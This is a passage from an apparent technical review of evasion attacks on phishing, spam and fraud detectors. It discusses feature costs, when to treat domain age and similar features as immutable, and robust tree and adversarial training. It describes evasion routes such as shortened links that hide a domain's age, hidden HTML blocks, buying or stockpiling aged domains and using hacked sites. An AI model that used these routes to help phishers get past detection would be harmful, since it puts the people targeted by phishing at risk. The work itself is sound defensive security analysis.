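The average survival rates that Allagan and colleagues report for the seven-feature set, between 0.042 and 0.049, are lower than their definition allows. Every detected page survives any budget below 1, because no change costs less than that, so the average over budgets from 0 to 18 must be at least 1/18, or about 0.056. The medians and the shares of blocked pages don't depend on this average, so they are safer to use.

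### Changing the prices

Allagan and colleagues repeated the search with different prices, using the gradient-boosted model and all thirty features.

| Change to the prices | Median cost | Top-three share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 89% |
| Surface prices doubled | 4 | 87% |
| Surface prices tripled | 6 | 84% |
| Surface prices quadrupled | 8 | 82% |
| Middle prices halved or doubled | 2 | 89% |
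| Infrastructure prices halved | 2 | 88% |
| Infrastructure prices doubled | 2 | 90% |
| Certificate moved to the middle group | 2 | 84% |

They also ran fifty trials in which they multiplied each price by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2, and the median stayed at 2. So an analyst doesn't need an accurate price for an old domain when testing this detector.

The row with quadrupled surface prices is the most informative. A full surface change then costs 8, the same as a full infrastructure change, so the attacker no longer saves anything by editing links instead of ageing a domain. The same three features still ranked highest. The detector must rely on them heavily, and changing the infrastructure features must often not be enough to offset them. Allagan and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on what features cost to change and not on the complexity of the model. This row suggests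 that robustness also depends a good deal on which features the model has learned to rely on.

The same row shows roughly what would happen if infrastructure changes, such as buying an old domain, were as cheap as surface changes, because which evasion is cheapest depends only on relative prices. The median evasion would still cost as much as one full surface change. None of the tests covers a single purchase that improves several features at once.

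### Whether a better classifier could help

Allagan and colleagues offer a proof to explain why the four detectors agree. Let c be the price of the cheapest single change in the schedule. If a share α of the detected pages can get through after one change at that price, then

share of detected pages with MEC ≤ c is at least α.

If α is at least one half, the median cost is at most c. They conclude from this that no classifier can raise the cost for that share of pages unless the defender changes the features or the prices.

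The proof is correct, but it does little more than restate its assumption that many pages are one low-cost change away from passing. Whether they are depends on the classifier. Suppose a detector uses only domain age and flags every site with a −1 for that feature. The thirty available features and their costs are the same, but no surface edit will get a page past this detector, so evasion costs at least 4. It would be a poor detector, because it would flag every new business and miss every phishing page on an old domain, but it shows that the features and their costs alone don't determine the minimum cost of evasion.

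The results also show this dependence, though on a smaller scale. With all thirty features, at least a quarter of the pages got past logistic regression at a cost of 1, while fewer than a quarter got past each of the three tree ensembles at that cost.

The proof also doesn't explain the median of 2. The lowest-cost change has a cost of 1, and Allagan and colleagues report that 31% of pages pass at that cost with the full feature set. That share is too low for the proof to limit the median. They write that the median can't exceed the lowest cost in any of their feature sets, but their own median of 2 contradicts this. Only the set of seven surface features meets the proof's condition, with 62% of pages passing at a cost of 1 and a median of 1.

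It is also hard to explain why the share for the eight-feature set falls from 28% under the main schedule to 15% under the strict one, since the strict schedule allows every change that costs 1. Allagan and colleagues don't say which detector each figure comes from, so the two figures may come from different detectors.

Four detectors trained on one data set had the same median evasion cost. This result is useful but limited. Three of the four detectors are tree ensembles, and measuring costs in whole units can hide moderate differences between detectors. Allagan and colleagues trained all four for accuracy and none to make evasion expensive, so the result doesn't show what such training would achieve.

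The data set dates from 2015 and, as Allagan and colleagues acknowledge, lacks newer signals such as public certificate logs, a page's visual similarity to a brand and the behaviour of the page's scripts. They argue that surface features will be cheaper to change than infrastructure in any data set, which seems likely. Someone would still have to measure whether modern detectors rely on surface features as heavily as these did.

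### Half-steps that may not exist

The schedule sets a separate cost for the step from −1 to 0, and Allagan and colleagues describe all thirty features as having three values, but they don't list the values each feature takes in the data. Domain age could easily have only two, for younger and older than some threshold. In *Multi-SpacePhish*, Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti (2023) wrote a feature extractor with thresholds similar to those behind this data set, and it labels the length of an address as either suspicious or legitimate, with no middle value.

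If domain age has only two values, with 0 halfway between them, a search that raises it to 0 for a cost of 4 is testing a page that can't exist. The detectors will still score that page. In logistic regression, half the step changes the feature's contribution to the score by half as much. A tree only checks which side of a threshold the value falls on, so a 0 may have the same effect as the full step or no effect, depending on where the software put the threshold.

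This might explain the odd result under the strict schedule, where some pages couldn't get past the tree ensembles but every page got past logistic regression. The half-step is the only infrastructure upgrade that the strict schedule allows, and it lowers a page's phishing score under logistic regression whenever the feature has any weight. If attackers can't make the half-step in practice, some of those evasions are impossible.

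Another of the price tests suggests that half-steps affect the results. When Allagan and colleagues moved the certificate to the middle group in the eight-feature set, the median rose from 2 to 3. Only a half-step in the middle group costs exactly 3. Fewer than a quarter of the pages had passed the gradient-boosted model with a half-step of the certificate when it cost 1. So at least another quarter must now have passed with a half-step of some other middle feature, such as registration length or presence in Google's index, both of which would be easy to record with two values.

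An analyst with the data can settle this in minutes by listing the distinct values in each column and deleting the steps that never occur. Deleting them can only raise the calculated costs. It could affect surface features too, because the lowest cost of a real change to a two-valued surface feature is 2, not 1.

The full price of 6 for registration length looks too high for a change that takes minutes. The right figure depends partly on how many years the data set requires before it counts a registration as legitimate, because that determines the fee. The error probably matters little for the full feature set, where halving the middle prices left the median at 2. It may not matter much under the strict schedule either, because the search budget already covered the full upgrade at 6. A lower price would help only a page that needed the savings for another change.

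The cost of 2 assigned to the certificate feature could instead be too low, and that error would matter more because so many evasions change this feature. Allagan and colleagues assume that a free certificate is enough to reach +1. A newly obtained one might not be enough if the feature's value in the data set also depends on the certificate's issuer or age.

### Edits to real pages

Allagan and colleagues changed numbers in a table, but in 2022 Apruzzese and colleagues changed the pages themselves, simulating an attacker who never sees the detector's verdict. They reported that easy, realistic edits cut detection rates by 3% to 10%, and that some detectors were unaffected. Yuan and colleagues give the results for each detector in an extended version of the study.

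The researchers tested 18 detectors, one for each combination of three algorithms (logistic regression, random forests and a neural network), three feature sets (the page's address, its HTML, or both) and two collections of pages (δPhish and Zenodo). They retrained each detector 50 times on different random splits of the data to separate real effects from chance. They then applied the attacks to 100 detected phishing pages from each collection. The strongest of the low-effort attacks replaced the page's address with a shortened link and altered the links in its HTML, either by adding hidden ones or by rewriting existing ones so that the feature extractor would overlook them.

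Among the detectors that used both address and HTML, the loss in detection varied widely. On δPhish, logistic regression went from catching 86% of the pages to 36%, while the random forest and the neural network fell from nearly 95% to about 80%. On Zenodo, logistic regression again did badly, the neural network lost a little, and the random forest showed no statistically significant change. The researchers call this random forest unaffected, but the result doesn't rule out a loss. The range of 3% to 10% therefore leaves out the worst cases. Its ends match the losses of the random forests that used only HTML, which were 3% on Zenodo and 10% on δPhish.

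A shortened link hides the age of the phisher's domain from the feature extractor. The 57 features include domain age, registration length and page rank, and the extractor looks them up for whatever domain appears in the address. It doesn't follow redirects, so it looks up the shortening service's domain instead of the phisher's. When Yuan and colleagues worked out which features a shortened link would change, they set all three to legitimate values. In Allagan and colleagues' main schedule, those three changes would cost 8, 6 and 8. The total of 22 is beyond the limit of their search, but a phisher can make all three changes in a few seconds by shortening the link.

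The trick has a drawback, because the extractor also checks for well-known shortening services and treats them as suspicious. One random forest that used only the address caught 56% of the δPhish pages before the attack and about 84% after it, even though the attack had given the phisher an old domain. A defender can also remove the old domain's advantage by following the redirect before computing any features.

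The extended study tested many more HTML edits, and one of them lowered detection far more than the original pair. Adding a large block of hidden content to the page cut the detection rate of a random forest on δPhish from 94.5% to 3.7% when it used all the features, and from 94.7% to zero when it used only HTML. In the abstract, Yuan and colleagues attribute a fall from 0.95 to 0 to attacks that combine page edits with tampering inside the detector. But the page edit alone had already brought the HTML-only detector's rate to zero, so the attacker didn't need to tamper with the detector.

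The figure of 3% to 10% is thus an estimate for two particular edits, not a limit on what easy edits can do. The fall to zero also calls for some caution, because it comes from the most effective of 11 invisible edits, and a phisher who can't see the detector's verdicts wouldn't know which one to choose. The same edit also had very different effects on eight detectors from a security competition. The average phishing probability fell from about 0.9 to 0.02 for two detectors and to about 0.5 for two others, but rose slightly for the remaining four.

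The 72% to 78% success rate that Allagan and colleagues found at a budget of 2 is for a more capable attacker than the one in the earlier studies. Their attacker tailors the changes to each page, knows when one has worked, and can improve one feature without affecting the others. The attacker in the earlier studies makes the same edits to every page without knowing whether they work, and sometimes makes a page easier to detect. Most phishers are probably closer to this second attacker, but one who can run their own copy of the detector is closer to the first.

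Attacks that were harder to carry out weren't always more effective. An attacker has to break in to tamper with the detector's internal calculations, yet several attacks of this kind did less damage than the hidden content. Knowing how hard an attack is helps an analyst judge whether to expect it, but the analyst still has to test how much harm it does.

### A test that ignores costs

Some researchers still test phishing detectors with a norm bound. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (July 2026), Rajhans and Khawarev let the attacker raise or lower each feature by up to 0.3 standard deviations. Their phishing data covered 10,000 websites with 48 features.

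They describe these features as having two or three values, and for such features the bound doesn't allow any real change. Suppose a feature is 0 or 1 and each value is equally common. Its standard deviation is 0.5, so the attacker may move it by 0.15. A page either has a form that sends passwords to another site or it doesn't, and no edit will give it 0.15 of one. In general, if a share p of the pages has the value 1, the two values are

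1 / √(p(1 − p))

standard deviations apart, which is never less than 2. For a feature with three evenly spaced values, neighbouring values are at least 1 standard deviation apart. Both distances are well above 0.3.

Rajhans and Khawarev also mention features with a wide range of values, such as the length of an address. For those features, the bound can allow a realistic edit. But like any norm bound, it would let an attacker add age to a domain as easily as they could add characters to an address.

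Their results also show that testing with only one attack can make a detector look much more robust than it is. They averaged each detector's accuracy over a series of bounds from 0 to 0.3, and XGBoost scored 0.98 under one attack and 0.36 under another. The first attack estimates how the score responds to tiny changes in each feature. A tree ensemble's score stays flat until a value crosses a threshold, so these estimates gave the attack almost no information about which changes would help. An exact search like the one Allagan and colleagues used doesn't have this problem.

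Even the lower score is hard to translate into a phisher's chances of evading detection. Rajhans and Khawarev acknowledge that their attacks can produce combinations of features that no real item could have, which makes evasion look easier than it is. But the bound also has the opposite effect, because it excludes ordinary edits. In the data that Allagan and colleagues used, changing a feature from −1 to +1 moves it by at least two standard deviations, more than six times what the bound allows, yet a phisher can make that change to a page's links in an afternoon.

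## Deciding when a feature should be immutable

Giving a change infinite cost rules out every evasion that uses it, however low the other costs are. If the infinite cost is wrong, accurate costs for other changes can't correct the error. In the three-feature example, an analyst who treated domain age as immutable could mistake an evasion with a cost of 3 for an impossible one. Each infinite cost therefore needs a reason, and the common reasons don't hold for every attacker or permanently.

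### Four reasons that are easy to confuse

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies that introduced or applied attacks on models for tabular data. It defines features that must stay fixed as those that are immutable by nature, such as blood group, and those that an attacker would find too costly or impractical to change. Researchers usually handle both with a mask, a list of features that the attack program may not change. The mask doesn't record why a feature is on the list, so a later reader can't tell when it should be removed.

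| Reason for fixing the feature | Example | When the reason stops holding |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can change it | The creation date of an existing registration | The extractor reads another record or looks up another domain |
| The change takes too long | Ageing a new domain by 180 days for a page needed tomorrow | The attacker started earlier |
| The change costs too much | A $500 domain for a phisher with $50 | Prices fall, or a richer attacker appears |
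| Only one direction is possible | A registered domain gets older but never younger | The attacker can replace the domain |

An infinite cost is appropriate only for a change that no attacker can make. If the obstacle is time or money, the analyst can enter the actual delay or price and let the assumed attacker's deadline or budget rule the change out. The search then gives the same result for that attacker as an infinite cost would, and readers can rerun it for an attacker with more money or time.

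If an attacker can change a feature in only one direction, only the blocked direction should have an infinite cost. The restriction may also be a modeling convenience rather than a real limit on attackers. Pierazzi and colleagues only add code to malicious apps, because adding code can't break the malicious part. Removing code would be risky for the attacker, but not impossible. Allagan and colleagues only let the attacker make features look more legitimate, but they acknowledge that real attackers have other options, such as adding harmless-looking content. These options would probably reduce or eliminate the share of pages that can't evade detection.

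### A procedure for one feature at a time

The analyst applies these steps to one feature in one direction, for a stated threat model.

1. Can the attacker alter or deceive what the extractor reads? List every route.
2. Can the attacker obtain an item that already has the wanted value? Add those routes to the list.
3. Could the strongest attacker in the threat model complete each route within the budget and deadline? Cross out the routes that are out of reach.
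4. Would the change defeat the attack's purpose? Cross out the routes that would.
5. If no route is left, enter an infinite cost. Otherwise, enter a lower bound on the cost of the cheapest remaining route.

The first question is whether an attacker can change the value the model receives, even if the underlying fact is fixed. A person's date of birth never changes, but a loan applicant can type a false one. Dyrmishi and colleagues give date of birth as an example of an immutable feature, which is right only if the lender checks it against a document that the applicant can't forge.

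The defender's processing can close some of these routes. Pierazzi and colleagues describe an earlier attack that adds entries to an Android app's manifest, the file that lists the permissions the app requests, among other things. A program that looks for unused permissions can remove the added entries before the app is classified. Similarly, a shortened link no longer makes a domain look old if the detector follows the redirect before checking the domain's age. The analyst should therefore apply the procedure to the detector as it runs in practice, including any cleaning steps.

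Disguises can also leave traces. Pierazzi and colleagues criticise one attack because simple checks could spot the traces it left in the altered apps. A later version of their framework, by Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]*, replaces the constraint of robustness to preprocessing with "absent artifacts". An analyst who knows of a check for such traces can rule out any route it would catch.

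An analyst can test whether a change defeats the attack's purpose. No program can decide in general whether two other programs behave alike, so Pierazzi and colleagues define "still works" by a set of tests that the altered item has to pass. For a phishing page, the tests could check that it loads and that a password typed into it reaches the phisher. A person also has to judge whether a visitor would still believe the page.

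Before accepting an empty list, the analyst should check whether any known malicious items already have the supposedly unreachable value. If 10% of the phishing pages in the training data have old domains, phishers evidently have a way to get them. Finding no such pages is weaker evidence that phishers can't get old domains, since they may not have needed them so far.

### Choosing an old domain instead of ageing a new one

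Most evasion tests start with a finished phishing page and apply changes that an attacker could make to it. They miss an important route, in which the phisher picks an old domain first and then builds the page on it. The domain's age never changes, so a model that covers only changes to finished pages has no cost for this route.

Suppose a new domain costs $10 and an old one costs $60. A page on the new domain can't pass the detector unless the domain's age changes, while the same page on the old domain needs only a $5 edit. A search that starts from the new domain and keeps age fixed returns an infinite cost. But the phisher can pass the detector by buying the old domain and making the edit for $65, which is $55 more than the new domain costs.

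To include this route, the analyst runs the search once for each kind of domain the phisher could start with:

cost of evasion = lowest value of [price of domain + MEC of the page built on it] − price of the usual domain.

Domain age can stay fixed within each search because the phisher chooses a domain before the search begins. Fixing it is therefore harmless if the analyst also runs searches that start from old domains. If every test page starts on the domain it had in the data, the results are misleading because the analysis leaves out the phisher's option of using an older domain.

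Pierazzi and colleagues made a similar choice with Android apps. They moved harmless code into malicious apps, and said their method would work just as well for moving malicious code into harmless apps. They didn't test this because they would have needed a data set with the malicious lines marked. An attacker who wrote the malicious code already knows which lines they are, and so wouldn't need that data set.

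An analyst who has only a table of feature values can imitate selection by copying values from one item to another. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe an attack by Shirazi and colleagues that replaces some of a phishing page's values with values from other phishing pages. Each copied value is attainable because some phisher has already obtained it, but the values may not be available together. It is therefore safer to copy everything that comes with the domain (its age, registration length, traffic and page rank) from the same page.

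### Seven features put through the procedure

The table applies the procedure to seven features that a phishing or fraud detector might use. Each row covers changing the feature in the direction that makes the item look more legitimate.

| Feature | Altering or deceiving the reading | Getting the value ready-made | Entry in the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain age | Not in the registry's record, but the extractor may look up a different domain | Old domains, hacked sites | Depends on the attacker |
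| Registration length | Pay for more years | Domains with years left to run | The fee |
| Certificate | Get a free one | Hacked sites, hosting platforms | Close to zero for the basic kind |
| Traffic rank | Perhaps with automated visits | Established or hacked sites | Finite, often shared with domain age |
| Account age | Not in the provider's records | Old accounts that others opened | Finite if the attacker can wait, buy or break in |
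| Server location | Rent a server elsewhere, or put another company's server in front | Hacked machines in the right place | Usually the price of a server |
| Form that collects passwords | Change its code or destination | Ready-made phishing kits | Close to zero for the code, infinite for the function |

The certificate row changes if the detector accepts only certificates whose issuer has checked a company's identity, because a phisher can't get one for free in minutes. But a hacked company website may already have one, so an infinite cost is justified only if the threat model also excludes hacked sites.

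Allagan and colleagues expect changes to traffic to take weeks or months, which is reasonable for a phisher who has to attract visitors but not for one who takes over a site that already has them. Automated visits might work, depending on how the ranking company counts visits, so the analyst has to check that before estimating their cost.

Account age is much like domain age. An attacker can't change the creation date of an email or social media account, but can open accounts early and wait. Free accounts have no renewal fee, so stockpiling them can be even cheaper than stockpiling domains, provided the company doesn't close inactive ones. An attacker can also take over someone else's old account, although a sudden change in how it is used may attract attention.

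Server location shows why an entry shouldn't be copied from one detector to another just because the features have similar names. Chen and colleagues gave a high cost to shortening the distance covered by a chain of redirects, but that cost applies to spammers who rely on hacked machines. A phisher who rents one server can choose its country when ordering it. If the page sits behind a content delivery network, which passes on pages from its own servers, the extractor may record the network's location instead of the server's.

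The password form is the only row with an infinite entry for every attacker, but that entry applies only to having a form, since a page that can't collect passwords is useless to the phisher. The feature in Allagan and colleagues' data records where the form sends what the visitor types, and it is one of the three surface features changed most often in the cheapest evasions. An analyst who made this feature immutable because phishers need a form would exclude from the analysis one of the main routes past the detector.

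### Domain age for three attackers

Whether to treat domain age as immutable depends on the detector as well as the attacker. For example, a detector might follow redirects, require a domain to have been created at least 180 days ago, and give pages on hosting platforms no credit for the platform's age.

| Attacker | Means | Cheapest route | Cost of reaching 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-day campaign | $50, one day, no access to hacked sites | None, if no suitable old domain is on sale in time for $50 or less | Infinite |
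| Stockpiler | A stock of domains registered over the past six months | Use the oldest one | About $1 more than a new domain, plus losses |
| Well-funded buyer | Thousands of dollars and two weeks | Buy a domain that kept its creation date | The lowest price of any usable old domain |

The infinite cost for the one-day campaign depends on every condition in its row. If the phisher has access to a hacked site, the cost becomes finite. If the detector accepts a hosting platform's age, the cost falls to almost zero. An analyst who writes only "domain age is immutable" omits these conditions.

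For the stockpiler, whether domain age is immutable also depends on the threshold. Six months after the first registrations, the stockpiler has 180-day-old domains, but would have to keep them for another 18 months to meet a two-year threshold. The analyst can enter a finite cost up to the age of the oldest domains in the stock and an infinite cost above it, as long as the threat model specifies when the stockpiling began.

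A well-funded buyer can get a domain of almost any age that is on the market. The average price of about $2,700 in Infoblox's sample is too high to serve as a lower bound on the attacker's cost, because it includes the value of visitors and search rankings. The analyst should use the low end of prices for old domains that kept their creation dates but don't have that added value.

At a threshold of 180 days, the stockpiler gets past the age check for less than the buyer does, even though the buyer has far more to spend. A detector meant to withstand all three attackers therefore needs to be designed around the stockpiler's lower cost.

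### How often published attacks fix features in place

Dyrmishi and colleagues collected their 53 studies in February and March 2025. Of these, 44 addressed realism in some form, including 33 (62% of the 53) that restricted which features the attacker could change. The most common requirement was valid types and ranges, in 38 studies, while 28 preserved relations between features. Only 13 studies imposed all three requirements.

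These counts show how many researchers considered the question, not how many answered it correctly. A study that fixed domain age without considering purchased domains would count as realistic, just like one that fixed a blood group, while a study that let the attacker change everything at realistic prices could count as unrealistic. The review also covers many kinds of data, and 19 of its studies focus on cybersecurity, so the 62% is not an estimate for phishing research.

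Five of the studies let the attacker change only features with little effect on how the attack works. Dyrmishi and colleagues warn that this leaves the attacker fewer options to search and may make the attack look weaker than it is. Treating the password form as immutable would have the same effect.

Some researchers classify features more finely than as fixed or changeable. According to the review, Teuffenbach and colleagues weight each feature by how hard it is to modify. Debicha and colleagues separate features an attacker can modify directly from those that depend on other features and those that are immutable. The dependent group is useful for analyzing phishing. A phisher can't set a page's traffic rank directly, but the rank changes when the page moves to another domain, so an analyst who masks it would miss part of what buying that domain achieves.

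### What each mistake costs

If an analyst wrongly treats a feature as immutable, the detector looks more robust than it is. Ordinary testing doesn't reveal the mistake because it leaves out attacks that change the feature. The defender may only find out when phishers start using those attacks. The apparent gain under Allagan and colleagues' strict schedule depended on this kind of assumption.

The opposite mistake is to let the simulated attacker make changes that no real attacker can. The defender may then remove a useful feature or train the detector to rely on it less. The resulting loss in accuracy does show up in ordinary tests. Allagan and colleagues' XGBoost detector misclassified about 362 test sites with only seven surface features, compared with about 97 with the full set. The smaller set also left out some surface features, so the missing infrastructure features don't account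 for the whole difference, but a defender who distrusted everything except surface features would see a similar kind of loss.

Chen and colleagues found that assuming a more powerful attacker, by training against wider ranges of feature changes, generally lowered accuracy and raised false alarms without necessarily making the detector more robust. They recommend trying several ranges and choosing one that balances accuracy and robustness.

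In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) measured how much impossible changes can distort a test. Their detector, a gradient-boosted model, classifies network traffic as harmless or as one of several kinds of attack, using four features: the number of bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol and the connection state. They ran existing evasion attacks on 1,000 records, first with the attacks unchanged and then with an extra step that turned each result into a valid record, with a whole number of bytes, one protocol and one state.

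| Evasion attack | Verdicts changed | Attack traffic passed off as harmless |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump, original | 81.8% | 100% |
| HopSkipJump, valid records only | 42.9% | 48.3% |
| Boundary Attack, original | 68.8% | 100% |
| Boundary Attack, valid records only | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| A2PM | 89.2% | 84.5% |

HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack both work by querying the model. Many of the records that evaded the detector in the attacks' original form were impossible, although the results made the detector look almost defenceless. HopSkipJump entered values as high as 247,739 in columns that can only contain 0 or 1. When Silva and colleagues discounted unrealistic records, the share of verdicts HopSkipJump changed fell from 81.8% to 0.12%.

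A2PM, which keeps to value ranges and combinations found in real data, changed more verdicts than any other attack in the test, and discounting impossible attacks didn't reduce its result at all. A defender who stopped after discarding the impossible attacks would miss this and wrongly conclude that the detector was safe. A realistic test also has to look for possible attacks that work.

Silva and colleagues summarise robustness with a score from 0 to 100. Against the strongest attacks, the detector scored 73 with the original versions and 13 with the valid ones. Most of that gap comes from A2PM, which they included only in the second group. Without it, their formula gives 55.5 instead of 13. The score of 73 is also hard to interpret, because the discount for impossible records applies to only two of its three parts. Those records still count in full towards the third part, the loss of accuracy,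 and account for nearly all of the 27 points deducted.

The comparison covers one model and one data set, and its rules define which records are valid, not which features are immutable. The simulated attacker could still change all four features, whether or not a real intruder could change them and keep the attack working. The comparison therefore supports the general warning about impossible changes, but it doesn't measure how much a wrong decision about domain age would distort a phishing test.

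Which mistake is worse depends on the harm done by false alarms and missed pages. If a detector blocks pages automatically and honest pages far outnumber phishing pages, even a small rise in false alarms can affect many people. If one missed page could expose a whole company, the defender may accept more false alarms to avoid relying on a feature that attackers might fake. When it's unclear whether attackers can change a feature, giving it a low finite cost is safer for testing robustness, but that isn't enough reason to drop the feature from the detector.

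### Reporting the results both ways

An analyst who isn't sure whether a feature is immutable should run the search twice, once with an infinite cost and once with the finite lower bound, and report both survival rates. The difference between the two rates is the part of the claimed robustness that depends on assuming the feature is immutable.

Allagan and colleagues' two schedules come close to this. With all thirty features, the choice of schedule hardly mattered, so readers don't need to decide whether a phisher can make a domain look fully legitimate. For the same eight-feature random forest and the same pages, changing that assumption raised the average survival rate from 0.104 under the main schedule to 0.247 under the strict one.

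Testing every combination of assumptions soon takes too many runs. Ten uncertain features, for example, would need 1,024. The analyst can start with two runs, one with all the uncertain features immutable and one with all of them at their lower-bound costs. If the results are close, the assumptions hardly matter. Otherwise, the analyst can make one group of features changeable at a time to find which assumption causes the difference.

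Features that an attacker can change with a single purchase should be grouped and tested together. Suppose 60% of pages survive when domain age and traffic are both immutable, and 58% survive when either one becomes changeable, so each assumption looks harmless alone. If survival drops to 30% when both become changeable, buying one established domain could undo half of the reported robustness. The analyst would see that only by testing the two features together.

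The report should also give the detector's accuracy with and without the uncertain features, so that a defender can see how much accuracy they would lose by removing them. Each infinite entry needs a short note of its conditions. For the one-day campaign, the note might read: "Registry creation date, upwards: infinite for a phisher with $50, one day and no hacked sites. Redirects followed, platform age ignored. Prices checked in October 2026."

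## Building detectors that cost more to evade

Once an analyst has found the cheapest evasions, the defender can try to make them more expensive. The defender can train the detector to rely less on features that attackers can change cheaply, or measure a feature differently. Registrars can also raise the price attackers pay for domains. Each of these changes has a side effect, usually more false alarms.

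### Growing trees with the attacker in mind

A training program normally grows a decision tree one split at a time. It tries every feature and every threshold between neighbouring values, and keeps the split that best separates legitimate items from malicious ones. But an attacker may easily be able to move the items nearest that split to the other side.

Chen and colleagues change how the program evaluates a split. They start with the permitted ranges, which represent how hard each feature is to change. The program then takes four steps for every candidate threshold.

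1. Find the training items that could cross the threshold. An item below it can cross if the largest permitted increase, h, would take it over. An item above it can cross if the largest permitted decrease, l, would take it under.
2. Leave all other items where they are.
3. Take the items that could cross, one at a time, and put each on whichever side makes the split worse.
4. Score the resulting split.

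The program keeps the split with the best score after step 4 and repeats the procedure on each side of it.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a diagram of six points, and the example here adds numbers to it. Six training pages have the values 1, 2, 3, 8, 9 and 12 for some feature. The pages at 9 and 12 are phishing, and the other four are legitimate. A value can rise by up to 1 or fall by up to 2.

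The score for the split is the average Gini impurity of its two sides, weighted by their number of pages. If a share p of the pages on one side is phishing, that side's impurity is 2p(1 − p), which is 0 when the side contains only one kind of page.

| Threshold | Pages that could cross | Impurity without an attack | Impurity after step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1, 2 and 3 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 2.5 | 2 and 3 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
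| 5.5 | None | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 8.5 | 8 and 9 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 10.5 | 12 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

Ordinary training produces a threshold of 8.5, which separates the pages perfectly. But the page at 8 can rise to 9, and the page at 9 can fall to 7. If both cross the threshold, the tree gets only four of the six pages right. Robust training produces a threshold of 5.5 because no page can cross it. The tree then gets five pages right with or without an attack, but it always flags the legitimate page at 8.

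The comparison depends on letting the attacker move legitimate pages, which a phisher has no reason to do. If only phishing pages can move, a threshold of 8.5 also gets five pages right under attack, and it gets all six right without an attack. The program would still choose 5.5 by a small margin, because the impurity at 8.5 would be 0.27. Chen and colleagues' method can keep harmless items fixed, but their main experiment applied the ranges to every item, which may have caused some of the false alarms they report.

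Step 3 places items one at a time because trying every arrangement would take too long. If 20 items could cross, there are about a million arrangements. This shortcut may miss the most harmful one, but on four standard data sets it found a more harmful arrangement than another team's earlier method in 88% to almost 100% of cases.

### What robust trees did for Twitter spam

Chen and colleagues tested the method on the Twitter spam detector whose features they had graded by cost. They trained 19 models, M1 to M19, with different permitted ranges. For comparison, they trained an ordinary model and used the other team's method to train three more, C1 to C3, which let every feature move by the same share of its range (3%, 5% or 10%). They then used an exact attack based on mixed-integer programming to find the lowest-cost evasions.

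The table gives results for seven of the models. False positives are the share of harmless items that the model flags. The fourth column shows how much spam each model catches if the defender adjusts the model's cut-off to allow 1% false positives. The average evasion cost uses the first of Chen and colleagues' four sets of weights.

| Model | Accuracy | False positives | Spam caught at 1% false positives | Average evasion cost |
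|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.38% | 0.89% | 99.7% | 0.010 |
| C1 | 96.59% | 5.49% | 81.8% | 0.080 |
| C2 | 94.51% | 7.27% | 79.1% | 0.133 |
| C3 | 91.89% | 11.96% | 69.3% | 0.156 |
| M1 | 98.24% | 2.05% | 96.1% | 0.099 |
| M2 | 96.54% | 4.09% | 79.5% | 0.106 |
| M6 | 97.82% | 2.65% | 91.6% | 0.104 |

In the main result, published in 2021, M2 cost 10.6 times as much to evade as the ordinary model, but its accuracy was almost three percentage points lower. False alarms rose from about 630 to about 2,900 on the 71,070 harmless test items.

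M6 beat C1 on accuracy, false positives and evasion cost under all four sets of weights. C2 and C3 cost even more to evade than M6 or M2, but they flagged 7% and 12% of harmless items. The models with cost-based ranges made evasion costly with fewer false positives than C2 and C3.

M1 looks like a better choice than M2 for most purposes. Its evasion cost is 7% lower, but it has half the false positives and catches far more spam when both models are held to 1% false positives. M5, which used the widest ranges of any model trained for the first set of weights, had 9.62% false positives and an evasion cost of 0.034, about a third of M2's.

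The experiment doesn't show how much of M6's lead over C1 came from using costs, because the two models differ in their training algorithm as well as their permitted ranges. On the four standard data sets, where both algorithms used uniform bounds, Chen and colleagues' algorithm alone made boosted trees 1.25 times as hard to evade on average. M6 costs 1.1 to 1.3 times as much to evade as C1, depending on the weights, so the algorithm could account for most of that difference. The comparison with the ordinary model has a similar problem, because that model had 30 trees and the others had 150 deeper ones.

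The 10.6-fold increase also starts from a very low cost. All features run from 0 to 1, and the lowest weight for a change is 1. An average cost of 0.106 therefore equals moving one feature with that weight by about a tenth of its range, compared with a hundredth for the ordinary model. These are changes to feature values, and nobody built the redirect chains that would produce them.

### Training against attackers who want a profit

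Neural networks need a different method, called adversarial training. At each step, the program alters the training items to fool the current model, then adjusts the model to classify the altered items correctly. Searching for the cheapest evasion each time would be too slow, because Kireev and colleagues' search can take thousands of queries per item.

They replace the search with 20 quick steps that follow the model's gradients. To make this possible, they let categories blend, so a payment could come from a device that is half Android phone and half iPhone. The simulated attacker can make every change that a real one could afford, plus some impossible ones. This is a cautious choice, but it may reduce accuracy somewhat.

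| Data set | Size | What the model detects | Attacker's assumed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwitterBot | 3,400 accounts | Bots | Number of followers |
| IEEECIS | About 600,000 payments | Card fraud | Amount of the payment |
| HomeCredit | 300,000 loan applications | Applicants who will default | Amount of the loan |

Subtracting the bots' costs in dollars from their gain in followers values each follower at $1, which seems generous. This matters little for the defences, because Kireev and colleagues tested those only on payments and loans. Removing the bot detector's changeable features had hardly lowered its accuracy, so a cleverer defence had almost no room to improve on that.

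The simplest version of the training assumes that the attacker has the same budget for every item. If that budget is $30, the detector gives up accuracy to guard a $20 payment against changes that would lose the fraudster money, but it doesn't guard a $2,000 payment against a $40 change.

Kireev and colleagues' alternative sets each item's budget at its gain minus a minimum profit, so large payments get more protection than small ones.

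The difference was clearest for loans. Training with a fixed budget hardly reduced what profit-seeking attackers could earn, and they could earn more against one model trained with a $4,000 budget than against an undefended model. Fixed budgets worked better for card fraud, but a $30 budget reduced accuracy so much that removing the changeable features would have been better.

Training with profit-based budgets reduced the success and earnings of profit-seeking attackers. It also gave some protection against attackers with a fixed budget. For loans, a minimum profit of $1 million cut the attack's success rate by 40% without affecting accuracy. Kireev and colleagues therefore recommend training with profit-based budgets when the defender doesn't know the attacker's goal.

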